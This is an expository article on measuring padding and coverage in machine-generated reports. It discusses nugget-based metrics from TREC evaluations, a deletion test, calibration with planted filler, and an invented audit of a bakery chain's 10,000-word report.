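When $\beta$ is 5, the long answer's 900 surplus characters lower its score only from 1.00 to 0.95. It would outscore the short answer until it reached 3,600 characters, so a program can raise its score by writing six times as much to find one more nugget. The padded bread answer also scores 0.95.

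The weight on recall also affected the rankings in the pilot. One program averaged 165 characters per response and came fourth when $\beta$ was 5, but first when Voorhees gave recall less weight. The same change moved the wordiest program, which averaged 1,237 characters, from sixth place to last.

An allowance of 100 characters is enough to state that Reeve was an actor but may be too little to explain why cold makes starch crystallise faster. For long reports that need arguments and evidence, the evaluator would need a different allowance or another way to detect excess.

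### Automatic versions mostly drop the charge

Writing and matching nuggets by hand is slow. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that assessors at TREC 2024 took about two and a half hours per question to write a list of nuggets. The paper's AutoNuggetizer uses GPT-4o to build the list from relevant documents, label each nugget vital or optional, and keep at most 20. GPT-4o then decides whether an answer supports each nugget fully, partly or not at all. The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

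Other methods use questions in place of statements. In Farzi and Dietz (2024), in *An Exam-based Evaluation Approach Beyond Traditional Relevance Judgments*, the method is called EXAM, and a language model tries to answer a list of exam questions from the text. If $Q$ is the list and $P$ the set of passages in the text, the coverage score is

$$\text{EXAM Cover} = \frac{\text{questions in } Q \text{ that at least one passage in } P \text{ answers}}{\text{all questions in } Q}$$

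A question counts once, however many passages answer it. Repetition therefore earns nothing, but it costs nothing either.

*On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) proposes nuggets, each made up of a question and its acceptable answers. A source document must support each answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used this approach to evaluate programs that write reports from news stories in four languages. The requests described the reader as well as the subject. One came from an archaeologist planning fieldwork at Machu Picchu who wanted to know about theories of its construction. Assessors wrote an average of 16 nugget questions per request.

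*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) automates writing such questions. It generates questions and answers from each document, merges questions that mean the same thing, and selects 20. For example, it would merge two questions about the height of the Statue of Liberty and accept either 305 feet or 93 metres as the answer.

Researchers test these methods by checking how closely the resulting rankings of competing systems match rankings based on human judgements. They measure the match with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if the two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

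| Method | Who wrote the nuggets or questions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| AutoNuggetizer, compared with lists that people edited | Model | 0.89 |
| AutoNuggetizer, compared with lists that people wrote | Model | 0.73 |
| EXAM with textbook questions | People | 0.84 |
| EXAM with generated questions | Model | 0.69 |
| RAGTIME's automatic scoring | People | 0.55 |
| DoGMaTiQ with the same automatic scoring | Model | 0.51 |

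A $\tau$ of 0.89 means agreement on about 94% of pairs, and 0.51 on about 75%. The rows come from different contests, so they don't show which method is best. But in RAGTIME, replacing human questions with generated ones lowered agreement only slightly. Li and colleagues' own run with the human questions gave 0.58, so most of the disagreement came from the automatic matching, not the questions.

None of these scores penalises length. Instead, the contests set limits of 400 words for AutoNuggetizer's answers and 2,000 or 10,000 characters for RAGTIME's reports, and the RAGTIME organisers cut off anything beyond the limit. Filler within the limit doesn't lower the score unless it displaces useful content.

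One of RAGTIME's own baseline programs shows the effect. Its reports averaged 1,319 characters whichever limit applied. The automatic scoring combines coverage with how well the citations support each sentence. The program got the same score both times, but ranked second among the short reports and 29th among the long ones because other programs used the extra space to cover more nuggets. The added coverage benefits a reader who wants 10,000 characters, but the score doesn't account for the extra reading.

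Evaluators have reasons not to penalise material outside the nugget list. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* describes nuggets as "opinions instead of facts", because the assessor decides what a report must contain. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025), on an earlier contest with similar rules, explains that reports may include supported information outside the list because systems and assessors can disagree about what is crucial. Under the 2024 proposal, introductory and summarising sentences can also go unscored because they need no citation. This protects useful summaries, but it also leaves empty framing unpenalised.

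RAGTIME's human assessors compared 24,399 report sentences with the nuggets and found at least one nugget in 9,485 of them, or 39%. The other 61% didn't help with any question on the list, but they can't all be padding, since some will have given necessary context or good information that the assessors had left out. No program covered more than about 23% of the nuggets, according to the assessors.

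*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that penalises irrelevant information in source passages, rather than in finished answers. A model scores each passage from 0 to 4 by how many parts of the request the passage covers in detail, then deducts one point for some irrelevant information or two for a lot. An evaluator could apply the same rule to each section of a report if the model can recognise irrelevant text.

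### Good rankings, unreliable verdicts

A method that ranks systems much as people do may still judge a single report poorly. AutoNuggetizer's $\tau$ of 0.89 is for scores averaged over many questions. When it ranked the answers to a single question, the average $\tau$ with the human ranking was only 0.49. This rose to 0.66 when people edited the nuggets and GPT-4o only matched them to the answers, which suggests that an evaluator with limited time should spend it editing the list of nuggets. EXAM ranked systems in nearly the same order as assessors did, but its verdicts on individual passages hardly agreed with theirs (a kappa of 0.08).

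Rankings are also easier to reproduce when some systems are very bad. Li and colleagues cite an analysis by Clarke and Dietz in which $\tau$ fell from 0.89 for 75 systems to 0.51 for the best 20. None of these correlations measures padding. Farzi and Dietz note that the official rankings they compared with did not penalise redundancy, so a method could match those rankings perfectly without detecting redundancy.

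Using one model for both writing and scoring can also skew the scores. Ten of the RAGTIME entries came from a program that plans its reports around nuggets it generates with Llama. When Li and colleagues also used Llama to write the test questions, these entries scored much higher relative to the others. Questions written by Claude didn't have this effect. For an audit, a person should write the first list without seeing the report or a model's suggestions, since Pradeep and colleagues suspect that assessors who edited a generated list stayed close to it.

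### The deletion test

An evaluator who has a list of questions can test a passage by deleting it. The evaluator then checks whether the rest of the document still answers every question the full document answered, and whether the remaining argument still makes sense. If both are true, the passage is a candidate for cutting.

*Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) includes a GPT-4o answer that suits this test. The answer, about 340 words long, responds to the question "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade". It opens by stating that African rulers captured people and supplied them to European traders as slaves. It ends with a 40-word summary that repeats this point and an earlier statement that the rulers' involvement was crucial to the trade. Deleting the summary seems to lose none of the 15 nuggets on AutoNuggetizer's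 list.

The same answer shows how the test can go wrong. At least four sentences state that the rulers captured and supplied slaves. Each looks removable because the others remain, but deleting all of them would remove the answer's main point. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving each deleted passage out while testing the next. Starting from the end keeps the first statement of each point, though a later one may be clearer.

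Another sentence lists the three stages of the triangular trade. No nugget covers them, so the question list gives no reason to keep the sentence. But the next sentence refers to "the first stage", which makes no sense without the list of stages, and a reader new to the term may need the explanation. Looking for broken references would catch the first problem, but only a better question list would catch the reader's need for an explanation. Dietz (2024), in *A Workbench for Autograding Retrieve/Generate Systems*, recommends adding questions whenever the scoring misses relevant passages, and the same applies when the deletion test would remove a passage that a reader wants to keep.

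Caveats and evidence are especially easy to mistake for padding. Suppose a report states that a treatment works and then mentions that the trial had 12 patients. Without the number of patients, the report still answers "Does the treatment work?", but the reader will trust the answer too much. The list of questions should therefore include some like "How strong is the evidence?"

A model that runs the test can also answer from memory instead of from the report, in which case deleting even an important passage appears to change nothing. Farzi and Dietz worded their prompt to discourage this. A stronger precaution is to require the model to quote the sentence that contains the answer, and to ask it each question once without the report. If it answers correctly without the report, a person should check that question.

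Random mistakes can make padding look necessary. If the model wrongly fails 1% of questions and the list has 30, there is a 26% chance that at least one answer seems to disappear after a harmless deletion. The evaluator should ask any failed question again before concluding that the deleted passage was necessary.

### Calibration with planted filler

The deletion test and a model judge that looks for padding will both miss some filler and flag some sound text. The evaluator can measure how often either method misses filler by adding filler to copies of a report and running the method on them. To measure false alarms, the evaluator also needs passages that careful readers consider sound.

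Let $s$ be the share of planted passages the detector catches, $f$ the share of sound passages it wrongly flags, and $q$ the share of the original report it flags. If the true share of padding is $\pi$, then $q = s\pi + f(1-\pi)$, so

$$\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose the detector catches 70% of planted passages, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones and flags 20% of the report. The estimated padded share is

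$$\frac{0.20 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.23$$

In a report of 100 passages, about 23 would be padding. The detector would catch 16 of these and wrongly flag four of the other 77, which gives the observed 20 flagged passages.

The formula assumes that the detector catches the model's own padding as often as it catches planted filler. Planted text is probably easier to spot, particularly if it comes from an unrelated document, as it did in the test of information gain by He, Kasiviswanathan and Janzing. The estimate will then be too low:

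| Share of the model's own padding that the detector really catches | True padded share when it flags 20% |
|---|---|
| 70% | 23% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 40% | 43% |

Better planted passages reduce this error. The evaluator can add paraphrases of distant paragraphs, accurate background that nobody asked for, and gradual changes of subject, then calculate the catch rate for each type. Passages that editors cut from the model's earlier reports are even better, because the model wrote them without being asked for filler.

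The number of planted passages also matters. If the 70% is based on 50 passages, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. That uncertainty alone means the padded share could be between 19% and 29%.

### An audit of a 10,000-word report

The following audit is an invented example. A bakery chain has asked a model whether its shops should switch from fresh dough to frozen, part-baked loaves. The operations director will use the model's 10,000-word report to decide.

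Before opening the report, the director and a baker write 20 questions. Twelve are vital, including "What would the freezers cost?", "How strong is the evidence on savings?" and "Can customers taste the difference?" The other eight are optional, such as "How did other chains make the change?"

To measure coverage, a model looks for an answer to each question and quotes the relevant sentences, which a person checks. The report answers nine of the vital questions and five of the optional ones. Voorhees's length allowance isn't useful here because it allows only 100 characters per nugget, or 1,400 for these fourteen. The report has about 50,000 characters, so its precision would be about 0.03 even if every paragraph were necessary.

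To measure support, the evaluator draws 100 claims at random from the report and checks them against outside sources. The sources support 88 of the claims. Since this is a sample, the share of supported claims in the whole report could plausibly be six points above or below 88%.

To estimate padding, the evaluator divides the report into 100 passages of about 100 words. A model judge compares each passage with the earlier text and the question list, and flags it if it repeats something or doesn't help answer any listed question. It flags 12 passages as redundant and eight as irrelevant. In a trial with planted filler, the judge caught 70% of the filler and wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages. Correcting the 20% flag rate for these errors gives an estimate of 23% padding.

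Two human readers read the whole report, then judge 60 passages in random order without knowing which were flagged. The 60 are the 20 flagged passages and 40 chosen at random from the other 80. A passage counts as padding in the table only if both readers agree. For simplicity, we assume that no passage has both faults.

| | Redundant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages the judge flagged | 12 | 8 | 20 |
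| Flagged passages the readers confirmed | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Padding the readers found in 40 unflagged passages | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Estimate for all 80 unflagged passages | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| **Estimate for the whole report** | **22** | **10** | **32** |

The readers' estimate is 32%, with a 95% range of about 25% to 39%, well above the calibrated estimate of 23%. The judge evidently caught only about half of the model's own padding (16 of 32 passages), even though it had caught 70% of the planted padding. It did worse on redundant passages (10 of 22 caught) than on irrelevant ones (6 of 10).

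**Deletion.** The evaluator now removes the 24 passages that the readers marked and asks the 20 questions again. The shortened report no longer gives the cost of the freezers, because both passages that stated it are gone. One was an otherwise irrelevant passage on the history of refrigeration, and the other was a later passage that the readers marked as redundant. The evaluator restores the later passage. The report then has about 7,700 words and gives the original 14 answers.

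The director gets the results for the original report as separate figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Vital questions answered | 9 of 12 |
| Optional questions answered | 5 of 8 |
| Sampled claims with support | 88 of 100 |
| Redundant passages | About 22% |
| Irrelevant passages | About 10% |

Averaging these figures would hide the fact that each problem needs a different fix. An editor can remove the repetition in an afternoon, and someone with access to the sources can correct the unsupported claims, but the missing answers need new research. One of the three missing answers is whether customers can taste the difference, so the director can't yet make the decision from either version of the report.
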